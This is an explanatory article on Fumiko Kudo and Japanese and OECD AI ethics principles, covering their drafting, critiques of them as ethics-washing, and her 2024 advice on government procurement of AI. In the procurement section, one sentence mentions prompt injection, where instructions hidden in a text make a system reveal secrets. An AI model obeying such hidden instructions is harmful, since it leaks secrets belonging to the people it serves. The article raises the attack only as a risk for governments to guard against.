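# Fumiko Kudo on Japanese and international AI ethics principles

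## The Japanese and OECD AI principles of 2017 to 2019, and who wrote them

Fumiko Kudo is a Japanese researcher in information law who has advised her government on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). She is a Specially Appointed Associate Professor at the University of Osaka's research centre on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of new technology. *Fumiko Kudo* is also the title of a short biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. According to that biography, she previously worked at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan, among other places, and co-authored two Japanese books, *AI and the Constitution* and *Robots, AI, and the Law*. In 2023 she organised the Digital Transformation Summit, an official public-private G7 event. She has also sat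 on the Cabinet Office's Panel on AI Systems, which began in August 2024 and made recommendations that laid the groundwork for Japan's AI legislation. Her writing on AI rules dates back at least to a 2018 book chapter.

Around that time governments, companies and professional societies were publishing AI ethics principles, which state the values that AI development and use should respect. Lawyers class these principles as soft law, along with guidelines and technical standards, because they shape conduct but normally aren't legally binding. A company that ignores a guideline mostly risks its reputation or a stricter rule later, whereas one that breaks hard law, such as a statute, can end up in court. Of the four soft-law documents from 2017 to 2019 that matter most here, Japanese committees wrote three and Japanese delegates worked on the fourth.

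### The four documents

The work began in April 2016, when Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers. According to Tsuchiya's (2018) slides for a United Nations forum, Japan handed out a tentative proposal with eight principles for AI research and development, and the other countries agreed when the Japanese minister proposed taking the subject further. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) then convened an expert body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. In July 2017 the conference published its draft AI R&D Guidelines, which now had nine principles, as a basis for discussion at the G7 and the OECD.

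| Document | Issuing body | Addressees | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines, 28 July 2017 | MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society | Developers | Collaboration; transparency; controllability; safety; security; privacy; ethics; user assistance; accountability |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 29 March 2019 | Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council | Society, especially legislative and administrative bodies | Human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; innovation |
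| OECD principles, 22 May 2019 | OECD Council | Everyone with a stake in AI, especially those who build or run it | Inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability |
| AI Utilization Guidelines, 9 August 2019 | MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society | Service providers, business users, data providers and, more lightly, consumers | Proper utilization; data quality; collaboration; safety; security; privacy; dignity and autonomy; fairness; transparency; accountability |

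All four are soft law, but in different ways. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* has two layers. The seven principles in the table concern the state and society at large, and several read like a policy programme, with goals such as AI literacy from early childhood onwards or regulatory reform to remove obstacles to innovation. The second layer is for developers and businesses. The council expected them to draw up and comply with their own principles rather than giving them a list, and it wanted countries to share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The first of the seven principles forbids uses of AI that infringe the fundamental rights in the Constitution, but hard law already protects those rights, and the principle adds no new way to enforce them.

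The OECD text is a formal Recommendation of the organisation's Council, which commits adhering countries politically but not legally. OECD's *AISIS outcomes*, a set of slides, counts 42 adherents at adoption, 36 of them OECD members, and describes the text as the basis for the G20's AI principles of June 2019. The Recommendation contains five principles and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The OECD revised it in 2024. The unofficial Japanese translation, OECD's *人工知能に関する理事会勧告*, includes new wording on disinformation and on the means to override, repair or retire a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The text also requires an OECD committee to report on implementation within five years, a kind of follow-up that the Japanese texts lack.

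The last and most practical of the four was the *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン* (AI Utilization Guidelines, 2019), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It includes a commentary on each of its ten principles and a chart of the stage at which each one matters, from building a model to running it. The conference intended it as a manual for companies writing the principles that the Cabinet Office expected of them. According to a footnote, nobody should apply the text as strictly as a statute. Users of AI choose which of the ten principles suit their case and decide for themselves how fully to apply them.

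### One demand in four versions

All four documents cover transparency and accountability, so these two principles are a fair test of how much the texts have in common. MIC put the wording side by side in *AIガイドライン比較表*, a comparison table of nine Japanese and foreign documents.

Under the 2017 draft, developers should "pay attention" to whether a system's inputs and outputs can be verified and whether its judgments can be explained. This principle covers systems that may affect life, liberty, privacy or property, but according to a note, it does not envisage the disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data. Developers should also "endeavour" to be accountable to users and other stakeholders, chiefly by giving them information and hearing their views.

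The Cabinet Office's council combined both ideas with fairness in one principle. Under this principle, people should receive explanations suited to the situation: that AI is in use, how the data were obtained and used, and what ensures that the results are appropriate. This is more concrete about what people should learn, but the passage does not specify who must provide the explanation.

The OECD principles, by contrast, assign responsibility to "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's life cycle. These actors should provide meaningful information and be accountable for the system's proper functioning, each according to their role. In the current text, the information should also enable people adversely affected by a system to challenge its output. The 2024 revision changed accountability more than transparency. It moved the duties to keep data and decisions traceable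 and to manage risk continuously from robustness and safety to accountability, so an actor who claims to be accountable is also expected to have the records to show it.

The Utilization Guidelines keep the mild verbs of 2017 but add much more detailed guidance. Service providers and business users should keep logs and be able to explain results where AI gravely affects someone's rights. Public bodies should do so with the rule of law and due process in mind. Service providers and business users should also publish a policy on their use of AI when its judgments directly affect consumers or third parties, though not necessarily when a human really makes the final decision. A footnote gives a demanding definition of accountability, which includes identifying who is responsible, giving the people affected a proper reason, and compensating them where necessary. The principle itself still calls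 on users only to endeavour to be accountable. Consumers who doubt a result are advised that it would be "desirable" to ask the provider about it, but this advice gives them no basis for challenging the result.

The documents agree on the headings, and in 2019 the MIC conference took this as a sign that an international consensus on the concepts was close. Hatakeyama and Oiso (2023), in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*, checked that view against a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, which sorted the contents of 116 sets of AI guidelines under eleven values. The two Keio University researchers searched both MIC guidelines for the corresponding terms and for passages with the same meaning, then compared the points made under each value. They found ten of the eleven values, all except solidarity, which they regard as a specifically European usage.

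They found that principles with the same labels differed in substance. On preventing harm, the international documents deal with cyberwar and military use, while the MIC texts concentrate on technical safety and proper use and leave out emergencies such as disasters and pandemics. On sustainability, the Japanese texts present AI as a solution to social problems and do not mention its energy consumption. On fairness, the Japanese texts give consumers no right to object and expect them to inform themselves. The Japanese texts go further in some places. For example, the Utilization Guidelines warn people against confiding secrets to a pet robot out of affection, a danger that the authors single out as peculiar to AI. They rated transparency as a close match and discussed the gap over challenging a decision under fairness.

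The comparison leaves out the Social Principles and depends on two people's matching of translated terms. Hatakeyama and Oiso also describe the Council of Europe's sample as tilted towards Europe and America. Still, the omissions they list are easy to confirm in the guidelines.

### Who wrote them, and whether Kudo did

A fairly small group of experts wrote the Japanese texts. Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the MIC conference and the Cabinet Office's council. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, led the MIC subgroup on R&D principles and also sat on the council. Eleven of the council's 25 members also belonged to the MIC conference in 2019.

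OECD (2024) describes an expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to scope the OECD's AI principles. Chuo University (2019) reported that Hirano and Sudoh presented Japan's drafts at the second meeting, in Paris on 12 November 2018.

The best account of the drafting is James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), for which he interviewed three members of the Japanese committees. One told him that the MIC conference had combined existing principles from bodies such as the IEEE, an engineers' association, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Another recalled a dispute between computer scientists who thought humans would be unable to control future AI and legal scholars who insisted that humans must control it. They compromised on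 abstract soft law: "We refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code or hard law." A member of the Cabinet Office's council described a proposal to ban military AI, in the spirit of the constitutional article that renounces war. Most colleagues hesitated, and the council dropped the clause to keep the text acceptable internationally.

Kudo's name is not on any relevant membership list. The appendix to the Social Principles lists all 25 members of the 2019 council, and she is not among them. She is also not on any of four lists of MIC's conference and its subgroups. The first, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, is from 2016. Two undated lists are from the following years; the earlier includes the subgroup on R&D principles, and the later includes its successor. The fourth list is attached to the draft report of 2019 and adds a study group on AI governance. An undated list of MIC's AI economics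 study group does not include her either. The OECD's list of participants in the expert group has Sudoh and Hirano for Japan.

No evidence connects Kudo with the drafting of any of the four documents, and she was not a listed member of the MIC conference or of the council that finished the Social Principles. However, the government began work on the Social Principles in May 2018 with an earlier "review council", and no list of its members has been found. The OECD group included people who did not represent a country, so the two Japanese entries do not by themselves rule out her membership. Membership lists also do not show who advised informally or answered a public consultation.

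Her OECD biography credits her with "a key role in shaping AI policy" through expert advice, but it mentions none of the four texts, and the only government panel it names dates from 2024. By contrast, the OECD profile *Osamu Sudoh* states that he attended the expert group on Japan's behalf.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright judges the principles harshly, seeing Japan as a case of "ethics-washing" on a national scale. Critics use the term for adopting ethical principles in order to look responsible and put off regulation. Wright drew on official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023 and on the three interviews, each about an hour long, that he held in English in 2021.

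He first argues that the texts lack definitions of key terms and any means of enforcement. The 2017 drafters put the word "NOT" in capitals when they warned against treating their guidelines as a step towards regulation. ELSI, the approach that Japanese science policy has long favoured, in his view treats ethics as a set of problems to clear away after the engineering, so that society will accept the product. He also thinks the government valued the principles more for the international standing they brought than for any change in industry. Official documents, he argues, obscure present harms such as sex discrimination by dwelling on a future society transformed by AI. He cites a committee member, Arisa Ema, who calculated that women made up only 13.8 percent of the creators of the Social Principles, which describe a future society without gender barriers.

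Anyone can confirm from the documents that they contain no sanctions, but the claims about motive are weaker. They rest on inference from policy papers and on three interviews. The interviewees did not share his conclusion, and all three told him that the Japanese texts had helped to set the international agenda.

That is also the best argument for the principles, and it has some support from outside the committees. Jerry Sheehan of the OECD told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the organisation's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". MIC goes further and credits Japan's experts with a major contribution to the OECD draft, though the ministry is not a neutral judge of its own influence. On this view, the principles had to be vague for countries to agree on them. A text with penalties, or with the clause on military AI, would probably not have led to principles that both the United States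 and China could endorse at the G20. Hatakeyama and Oiso add that the MIC guidelines, though early, still cover most of the main points in the international debate.

There is little evidence on whether the principles influenced companies. Wright studied how committees produced the principles and did not examine what firms did with them. In the Utilization Guidelines, the MIC conference reported only that more businesses were adopting their own AI principles and that some had begun to seek approval for uses of AI from an in-house ethics committee.

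## Kudo's writing and talks on AI rules, 2018 to 2023

Kudo was writing about AI rules before most of these principles existed. She was one of thirteen contributors to Yanaga and Shishido's *Robot / AI to Ho* (April 2018), which her OECD biography calls *Robots, AI, and the Law*. Kudo, then a senior researcher at the company Makaira, wrote the second chapter, on international trends in legal policy.

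### Europe and America in 2018

George Shishido, one of the editors, summarised Kudo's chapter in his opening chapter. He says she compares Europe, where public bodies approach robots as an extension of manufacturing, with the United States, where the information and communications industry leads a debate on self-regulation. His summary is the best evidence of what she argued, since the headings in the table of contents only suggest which documents she discussed.

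One heading under Europe concerns guidelines on regulating robotics. It probably refers to the RoboLaw guidelines of September 2014, which came from an EU-funded research project. The project planned to survey the legal problems of robots systematically but ended up working from particular cases. Another heading, on civil-law rules for robotics, closely matches the title of a European Parliament resolution of February 2017. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation on who should pay when a robot causes harm, and attached a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers.

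The heading "Preparing for the future of AI", listed under the United States, almost certainly refers to the White House report of that name from October 2016. Most respondents to the White House's consultation advised against broad regulation of AI research and preferred to adapt existing rules. The remaining heading pairs the IT industry with legal policy. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies set up in September 2016, would fit there, though no heading names it. MIC later included the partnership's tenets in its comparison table of AI guidelines.

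Non-binding principles have a different role in each place. The European Parliament paired its voluntary code with a request for binding law. In the American debate, a company's principles were an alternative to law and depended on the company's willingness to keep them. Japan's documents fall somewhere in between. Public bodies convened the authors, as in Europe, but the drafters of 2017 insisted that their guidelines were not a step towards regulation. Neither the summary nor the headings show whether Kudo drew this comparison with Japan. Shishido covered the domestic debate himself. MIC's draft of 2017, the only one of the four documents that existed at the time, appears in a heading of a different chapter, by the administrative lawyer Akemi Yokota.

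Kudo's other chapter of 2018, in *AI and the Constitution*, is about elections. Yokota (2019) describes it in a review essay on the book. Kudo began with an imaginary contest of political fakes, modelled on the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a consultancy allegedly misused personal data to influence American voters. She then discussed what online platforms should do about fake news, under legislation or self-regulation. Platforms had already tried ranking fake stories lower and prompting people to vote. Some people see such measures as helpful nudges, while others call them "digital gerrymandering". Kudo pointed out that Japan's constitution contains too little about elections to settle the matter.

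One approach she discussed is "meta self-determination", the idea that people should be able to choose the digital environment that shapes their choices. A voter might, for instance, decide which system ranks the news they see. Kudo also raised practical questions about who would provide this choice, in what form, and with what remedy or means of compulsion if someone interfered with it. Critics raise similar questions about AI principles, but she was writing about elections. She accepted that the self-determining individual is partly a fiction, and saw this as a reason for the law to build institutions that support self-determination. She thought such support had become more necessary as technology made autonomous judgment harder.

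### The 2021 talk on ELSI

By 2021 Kudo was project strategy lead at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan. The Forum had set up the centre in July 2018 with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and a think tank, the Asia-Pacific Initiative. In the Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), the centre's first head, Chizuru Suga, compares it to a "skunk works", a small unit that works outside the normal hierarchy, and says it grew out of her frustration with regulators who could not keep up with technology. The centre's partners included Toyota, NEC and Salesforce, so Kudo was working for an organisation that wanted new technology to spread.

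She was open about this in "Mechanisms for bringing ELSI into society", an online talk she gave on 3 March 2021 for Osaka's ELSI centre, where she also held a visiting post. She joked that she had come to make a big wave of "ELSI-like things" and swallow up the audience. The centre published the talk and the discussion in *ELSI VOICE* No. 4 (January 2023).

Kudo argued that new technology could help with crises such as the pandemic and climate change but could also lead to abuse of power, entrenched prejudice and lost jobs. In her view, whoever introduces it therefore has a responsibility to act in advance, with employees, suppliers and local communities in mind as well as shareholders and customers. Since nobody yet knew what the right rules were, she thought governments and companies should share what had worked and what had failed. Her main example of how to do this was the Forum's network,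 which she said had more than 20 governance protocols, 35 governments and 70 companies, with projects on data flows, smart cities, digital currency, AI and the environment. She did not give a case in which a protocol had changed what a company or government did.

Kudo's slides for a 2022 METI meeting show more clearly what the Forum's AI projects produced. The Forum and the Singapore government developed a model framework, published in January 2019, that covers which values to protect and how to protect them. Narita Airport and NEC helped test a self-assessment questionnaire in a project on facial recognition for boarding aircraft. The framework and questionnaire are more practical than a list of principles, though companies were still free to ignore them.

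In the discussion, Kudo and Atsuo Kishimoto, the head of the ELSI centre, described their own attempt at an outside check on COCOA, Japan's phone app for telling people when they had been near someone with COVID-19. They first published a list of ten points to consider about contact tracing on 30 April 2020, and finished version 1.0 on 18 June, the day before the app's release. About three of the points dealt with privacy and security, and the rest with governance more broadly. Kudo thought the review was worthwhile because it came early and from outside government. Kishimoto replied that many non-profits and research institutes in Europe would respond to such a project, but that few bodies in Japan could. He was also unsure how useful their list had been, and neither named a feature of the app that changed because of it.

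Kudo then asked whether Japanese firms would eventually appoint chief ethics officers, as some foreign firms had, or leave ethics to management and personnel departments. Chu (朱喜哲), a philosopher who also worked for the advertising company Dentsu, doubted that a separate ethics department would work in Japan and expected management to take on the job. Kishimoto agreed, saying that a distinguished ethicist at the head of a new department would achieve little unless senior managers set up a process that covered legal, ethical and social questions together.

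The discussion was liveliest on ethics-washing, the charge that Wright levels at the Japanese principles. Kishimoto, who was helping to run an outside committee at his university, admitted that organisers tend to choose members who seem unlikely to say anything alarming. Ekou Yagi, who chaired the event, saw the opposite fault in her own field of risk and safety, where academics tended to argue from principle that something was dangerous but had no good answer when companies asked what to do instead. Chu thought the remedy was to keep talking after the first objection and work out together how a principle applied to the case.

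Kudo answered with an example from law. After a corporate scandal in Japan, lawyers often sit on an independent committee that investigates and publishes a report. Some committees have been too lenient or have come under the company's influence, and bar associations have responded with guidelines on professional ethics. She thought ELSI reviewers could learn from this but saw two complications. Ethics has no comparable professional body, so keeping reviewers in line is harder. Investigations also tend to find fault with a company's culture rather than with individuals, and she thought ethicists and anthropologists could take that analysis further than lawyers.

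This is her most specific proposal from these years for making ethical review credible. It is still soft law, but backed by a profession. Its weakness, which she identified herself, is that without a professional body, nobody is in a position to write or apply the guidelines.

Kishimoto described the alternative to expert endorsement as "co-creation", in which researchers work on a product with the company, though he worried about how much of their time it would take. Kudo liked the idea for companies developing something new, where an adviser should contribute as a member of the team, but thought someone with more distance should judge what went wrong after an accident. This partly addresses Wright's complaint about Japanese ELSI work, because the adviser joins before the engineering is done. It does not settle whether an adviser who joined the team could still stop the product.

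Kudo ended by urging people to be less aloof about values. She said many people agree that ethics or sustainability is important but then treat it as someone else's business. She wanted them to say which values they cared about and argue for them. She did not mention any of the four principle documents in the talk or the discussion.

### Shimpo's case for legal force

A year earlier, Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, had proposed a stronger remedy. In *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？* (Do AI Principles Work?), Shimpo (2020) predicted a boom in AI principles, some of them simply copied from others. He had found 97 sets of principles and guidelines in Japan and abroad, and about ten Japanese companies had published their own by January 2020.

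Some Japanese firms had already copied another company's privacy policy so carelessly that they left its name in. Japanese law did not require firms to publish a privacy policy, and failing to follow one was not in itself illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice and order the company to stop. According to Shimpo, a company that disobeys the order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

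Shimpo suggested two ways to give AI principles similar force. Japan could add them to the matters companies must disclose by law, or write them into a basic law on emerging technology. When he published eight draft principles for robots in 2015, critics objected that regulation would discourage development. This time he presented the basic law as a way to promote new technology. His main precedent was the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines. They were not binding either, but every OECD member has since passed legislation on personal data.

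The precedent shows that soft law can become hard law, but it is weaker evidence on whether companies take principles seriously in the meantime. Under an American-style disclosure duty, a company can also avoid breaking its promises by making vaguer ones. A basic law could deal with this by fixing the content of the principles, but without penalties or detailed rules it would only be a statement of policy. Still, Shimpo addressed what should happen to a company that publishes good principles and ignores them, which Kudo's proposals do not.

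### AI principles in practice, 2022 and 2023

Kudo came closest to discussing AI principles themselves on 7 March 2022. METI's agenda for that day lists her as a speaker on AI principles and public procurement at a study group on putting the principles into practice. A month earlier, MIC's secretariat had noted that attention in Japan and abroad was moving from writing principles to applying them. METI had published governance guidelines to help with this in July 2021, and the Washington think tank CSIS (2025) dates version 1.1 to January 2022.

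In her slides, Kudo argued that the specifications a government writes when it buys a system work as soft law. A supplier that wants the contract has to meet them, even though they do not regulate companies directly. The Forum had published guidelines for buying AI on this basis, and Kudo made the argument again in a submission to the Panel on AI Systems in December 2024.

Halfway through, the slides turn from theory to comments Kudo had heard from people on the ground. One said that adopting AI felt like something in the distant future. Another said they were stumbling long before they got to algorithmic bias, and a third said they could not even buy ordinary IT systems properly. Kudo did not name these people or say how many she had heard from, so the quotations illustrate the problem but do not show how common it was.

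She saw a certain idea of fairness and transparency as an obstacle. To prevent abuse of discretion, officials want to treat everyone alike and spend a fixed budget strictly according to the rules. That makes it hard to set a goal and adjust the means as a project develops, or to match precautions to risk. Annual budgets do not fit the pace of the technology, and contracts often go to the lowest bidder. Officials also worry so much about depending on one supplier that they neglect other things, such as building their own knowledge.

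Kudo's point is about fairness between bidders and does not count against fairness to the people an AI system affects. It does show how following one set of good principles can leave a public body unable to act on another. According to METI's minutes, which do not name the speakers, someone in the discussion asked whether officials could really write specifications around goals. The reply was that this was difficult, and that it helped to set and revise the goals at each stage of a project. The minutes also record that trials in Japan had shown that too much emphasis on fairness could hinder flexible development and the transfer of knowledge from suppliers, so buyers had to balance the Forum's guidelines against one another. The Forum's team was adapting the guidelines for Japan with the government's Digital Agency, and wanted to work out how to build fairness and privacy into purchasing.

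Kudo called METI's governance guidelines, which deal with applying AI principles, a "very wonderful" initiative and asked the ministry to be the first to follow them. She does not assess the Social Principles, the MIC guidelines or the OECD principles by name in any article, talk or interview found for 2018 to 2023.

Her work for the Forum also involved the G7. Her Digital Transformation Summit accompanied the 2023 meeting of G7 digital ministers, who cited it in their declaration, according to her OECD biography. The World Economic Forum reports that the centre's staff later presented the results to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. It also credits the centre's two events around the ministers' meeting with influencing their statement on an international framework for data flows and new principles for digital governance. However, the governance principles were discussed at the other event, the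 Agile Governance Summit of 27 April, and nothing in the Forum's account or Kudo's biography connects her with writing them.

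## Kudo's 2024 advice to the government on buying and using AI

Kudo next made her case about public procurement to the Cabinet Office, as a member of the Panel on AI Systems. The government set up the panel in July 2024, under its AI Strategy Council, to consider how Japan should regulate AI and whether this required legislation. Until then, Japan had relied mainly on guidelines and had not considered a law specifically about AI, according to the panel's interim report of February 2025.

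The panel had fourteen members. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, was the chair, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was deputy chair. The other members included lawyers, academics, industry representatives and one consumer adviser. Some people from the groups behind the earlier principles took part. Hirano, who had led MIC's work on R&D principles, was a member. The panel also held hearings with Sudoh, who had chaired the MIC conference, and Shishido, who had edited Kudo's 2018 chapter, as well as with Google, Microsoft, Meta and the city of Kobe.

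At the first meeting, on 2 August 2024, Prime Minister Kishida gave the panel four basic principles for making AI rules. First, the rules should deal with risk while promoting innovation, using guidelines as the base and scaling other measures to the size of the risk. Second, they should be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business. Third, they should be compatible with other countries' rules and follow international guidelines. Fourth, the government should buy and use AI properly, since its practice influences everyone else's.

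Kudo addressed the fourth principle in a submission for the panel's fifth meeting, on 26 December 2024. Her 18 slides, which are in the Cabinet Office's collection of members' submissions, mostly describe what other governments had done. Her own recommendations are on a single page.

### Why procurement matters

Public procurement by central and local governments and public-interest corporations amounts to roughly 10 to 15% of GDP in OECD countries, according to Kudo. Many countries use procurement to pursue other goals, such as protecting the environment or supporting small firms, an approach called strategic procurement. Kudo saw governments starting to do the same with AI.

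As in 2022, she saw government tender documents as a possible form of soft law. Her other example was ISMAP, the government's security assessment programme for cloud services. Ministries that handle confidential information are in principle supposed to choose services from its list, so a company that wants their business has good reason to qualify.

The hope is that private buyers will use the same standards. A survey by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, which another panel member submitted on the same day, gave some sign of demand for this. Respondents wanted criteria for buying AI that companies could consult as they consult ISMAP. But the government's purchasing power probably has less effect on the companies that matter most, because foreign firms supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and a Japanese ministry is unlikely to be among their largest customers.

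Kudo also described how generative AI had changed the risks that governments worried about. Before it, they worried mainly about systems that analyse data about people. Her examples were real-time facial recognition and similar techniques in public spaces, immigration screening, and the selection of children for nursery places. Such systems could invade privacy or discriminate, and officials might be unable to explain the results. With generative AI, attention moved to chatbots, translation and computer code. The new worries included false medical information and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make a system reveal secrets.

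In her slides, she also listed the risks that a government might adopt AI too late, depend too heavily on foreign services, or become too close to a particular supplier. Treating a failure to use AI as a risk fits her earlier complaints about slow and rigid purchasing.

### The tools Kudo presented

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment came out of a dispute in 2018, when the government was testing an AI system to speed up immigration applications and researchers at the University of Toronto published a report warning of discrimination and threats to privacy. A directive on automated decisions, which took effect in April 2019, covers systems that support or replace an official's judgment. The department responsible answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system at one of four levels of impact. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, and the government publishes the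 results on its website. In a memo to the panel, Hirano cited legal scholars who report that the rules also require peer review.

The World Economic Forum's June 2020 guidelines cover the purchase itself. The Forum published them with a workbook for officials and a report on a trial with the British government, and held workshops with Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Japan. Kudo had worked for the Forum's Japanese centre, so some of what she presented was her former employer's work.

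Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021, has two tiers. The first is for the public and covers a system's name, how and why an agency uses it, and where to find out more. The second is for specialists and covers who is responsible, what data the system uses, how it affects decisions, and what the agency has done about the risks. Kudo described the record as voluntary, but Britain had begun to make it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, though not for local councils.

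California's March 2024 guidelines cover only generative AI. They distinguish intentional purchases, where an agency sets out to buy a generative AI product, from incidental ones, where such AI turns out to be part of something else. The distinction matters because a supplier can add a text generator to ordinary office software without the buyer having thought about AI. Agencies must also name someone to monitor the product, and that person must take a training course.

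The American federal rules have changed most since Kudo wrote. Guidance from March 2024 gave agencies until 1 December that year to put specific safeguards in place, including against algorithmic discrimination, wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. It also required them to publish an annual list of these uses. Kudo warned that the coming change of administration might affect the 2023 executive order behind the guidance. The new administration revoked that order on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after her warning, and ordered a review of measures taken under it. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the guidance with a new memorandum, M-25-21, which still requires impact assessments for "high-impact" uses.

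Kudo's slides explain what these tools contain, but they include no evidence on whether any of them led to better decisions.

### An illustration: software for nursery places

Kudo lists nursery admissions as a use of AI but does not work through the case, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose a Japanese city wants to buy software that scores families' applications and allocates places. None of the foreign tools would apply, but the city could choose to use them.

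| Tool | What the city would do |
|---|---|
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Answer the questionnaire, adopt the safeguards for the resulting level and publish the result |
| World Economic Forum guidelines | Write the tender around goals, such as keeping siblings together, and have the supplier pass on its knowledge to staff |
| UK transparency record | Publish a short explanation for parents and a technical record for specialists |
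| US federal guidance of 2024 | Put safeguards against discrimination in place and include the software in a public list |
| California guidelines | Check whether the product includes generative AI and, if so, assess the risks and appoint a trained person to monitor it |

Suppose the supplier built the scoring on past admissions, and the software ranks parents with irregular working hours too low because few of them got places before. The Canadian questionnaire might lead the city to look for this before using the software, and outside reviewers could test for it. With a British-style record, a parent or journalist could at least find out which data went into the scores. Being on the ISMAP list wouldn't help, because ISMAP is about security, and secure software can still treat families unfairly.

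The California distinction would matter if the supplier later added a chatbot for parents' questions in a routine update, because the city would then have acquired generative AI without setting out to buy it. A family given the wrong application deadline by the chatbot could lose its place, even if the scoring was fair.

These tools mostly help a public body choose and supervise a system. A family that has already been refused also needs a reason and a way to have the decision reviewed. Kudo's slides do not discuss these needs, but Hirano's memo does. He suggested that a public body using AI for a decision against someone must guarantee due process, including notice and a hearing, and should write disclosure duties into the contract so that a supplier's secrecy does not prevent an explanation.

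Kudo's main example was a 2017 case in Houston, where a school district used a secret algorithm to rate and dismiss teachers. The court allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that unexplained low scores violated their right to due process, but the two sides settled before a final ruling. The court also let the teachers' lawyers and expert see the source code if they kept it confidential. If a city buys a system that scores families, a similar clause in the contract could protect the supplier's trade secrets while allowing a reviewer to check a family's score.

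### Her recommendations and the other submissions

Kudo concluded that Japan had acted fairly early on security risks. In May 2023, ministries agreed on rules for using ChatGPT and similar services, and by September those rules barred staff from entering confidential information into services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. She thought Japan now needed rules for responsible use based on concrete cases, and rules for responding to incidents.

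She also suggested an overall system for strategic procurement that would cover more than AI. European countries, the United States and South Korea had legal schemes for buying innovative products at different stages. A government can pay for research up to a prototype, place a large early order so that a new product can go into mass production, or do both. Japan's Accounts Act regulates purchasing procedures but has no comparable provisions, and Kudo wanted a broader system that included reporting and audits. This was the least developed of her proposals, though it addressed the problems with ordinary IT purchasing she had described in 2022.

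Hirano was much more critical of Japanese practice. He doubted that it followed OECD principle 1.3, which calls for explanations people can understand and a chance to challenge decisions. He was most concerned about hiring, where he saw vendors actively selling AI to employers despite evidence that such systems can discriminate and that software cannot reliably read emotions from faces. He also thought that asking applicants for consent, or having a human make the final decision, might merely legitimise a bad system. In a section of his memo headed "The problem that ethics alone is not enough", he suggested that regulators monitor self-regulation and threaten legislation if it fails.

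This criticism is striking because Hirano had presented Japan's drafts to the OECD's expert group. But Hirano phrased it as a suspicion and cited no measurements of how Japanese employers behave. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a joint meeting later that morning, record an unnamed member making the same point about hiring. This member mentioned a survey that had found low awareness of the OECD principles, which is easier to establish than whether companies follow them.

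Hirano also pointed out that soft law can have legal effects without new legislation. In a lawsuit over an injury, a court may use a guideline or technical standard to decide whether a company was negligent or its product defective. That would give companies another reason to take guidelines seriously, besides the contracts Kudo wrote about. This incentive depends on injured people being able to prove their case, and Hirano noted that opaque systems make this harder.

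The companies in the Keidanren survey wanted the government to rely mainly on existing law and soft law. They favoured new hard law only for risks that current statutes do not cover, and only after high-risk uses had been identified in each industry. On procurement, they asked for clear criteria and fair access to contracts, but also for government support for Japanese AI companies. Miho Naganuma of NEC, who presented the results, noted that these were not necessarily Keidanren's official views. The survey ran for less than two weeks, and the slides do not give the number of respondents. The percentages are consistent with as few as 48 responses, so the survey is weak evidence about Japanese business as a whole.

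Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University, described the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a more demanding model that, unlike the tools in Kudo's survey, is a binding treaty. Countries that join must assess risks to human rights and provide effective remedies when public bodies, or companies acting for them, use AI.

### What the government took up

The Cabinet Office's minutes of the meeting where the panel received Kudo's submission, *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), do not show what effect it had. They list members' comments without names, and none of the comments mentions the Canadian assessment or the other foreign tools.

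The timing also suggests that the main decision came before Kudo's presentation. The Cabinet Office's draft of the interim report, which the panel discussed that day, already recommended guidelines for buying AI and cited examples from Canada, California and the EU that also appear in Kudo's slides. Later that morning the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, announced that the government would prepare such guidelines by the following spring, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba confirmed the plan. Kudo may have influenced the draft at earlier meetings or in private, but the overlap could equally mean that she and the officials had read the same foreign documents.

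The panel adopted the final version on 4 February 2025, after a public consultation that drew 4,557 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the changes did not alter its substance. The report is close to the business survey in its general approach, since it would limit legal regulation to problems that companies cannot be expected to solve voluntarily. It acknowledges Hirano's concern about AI in hiring but recommends only that the government find out what is happening and consider a response.

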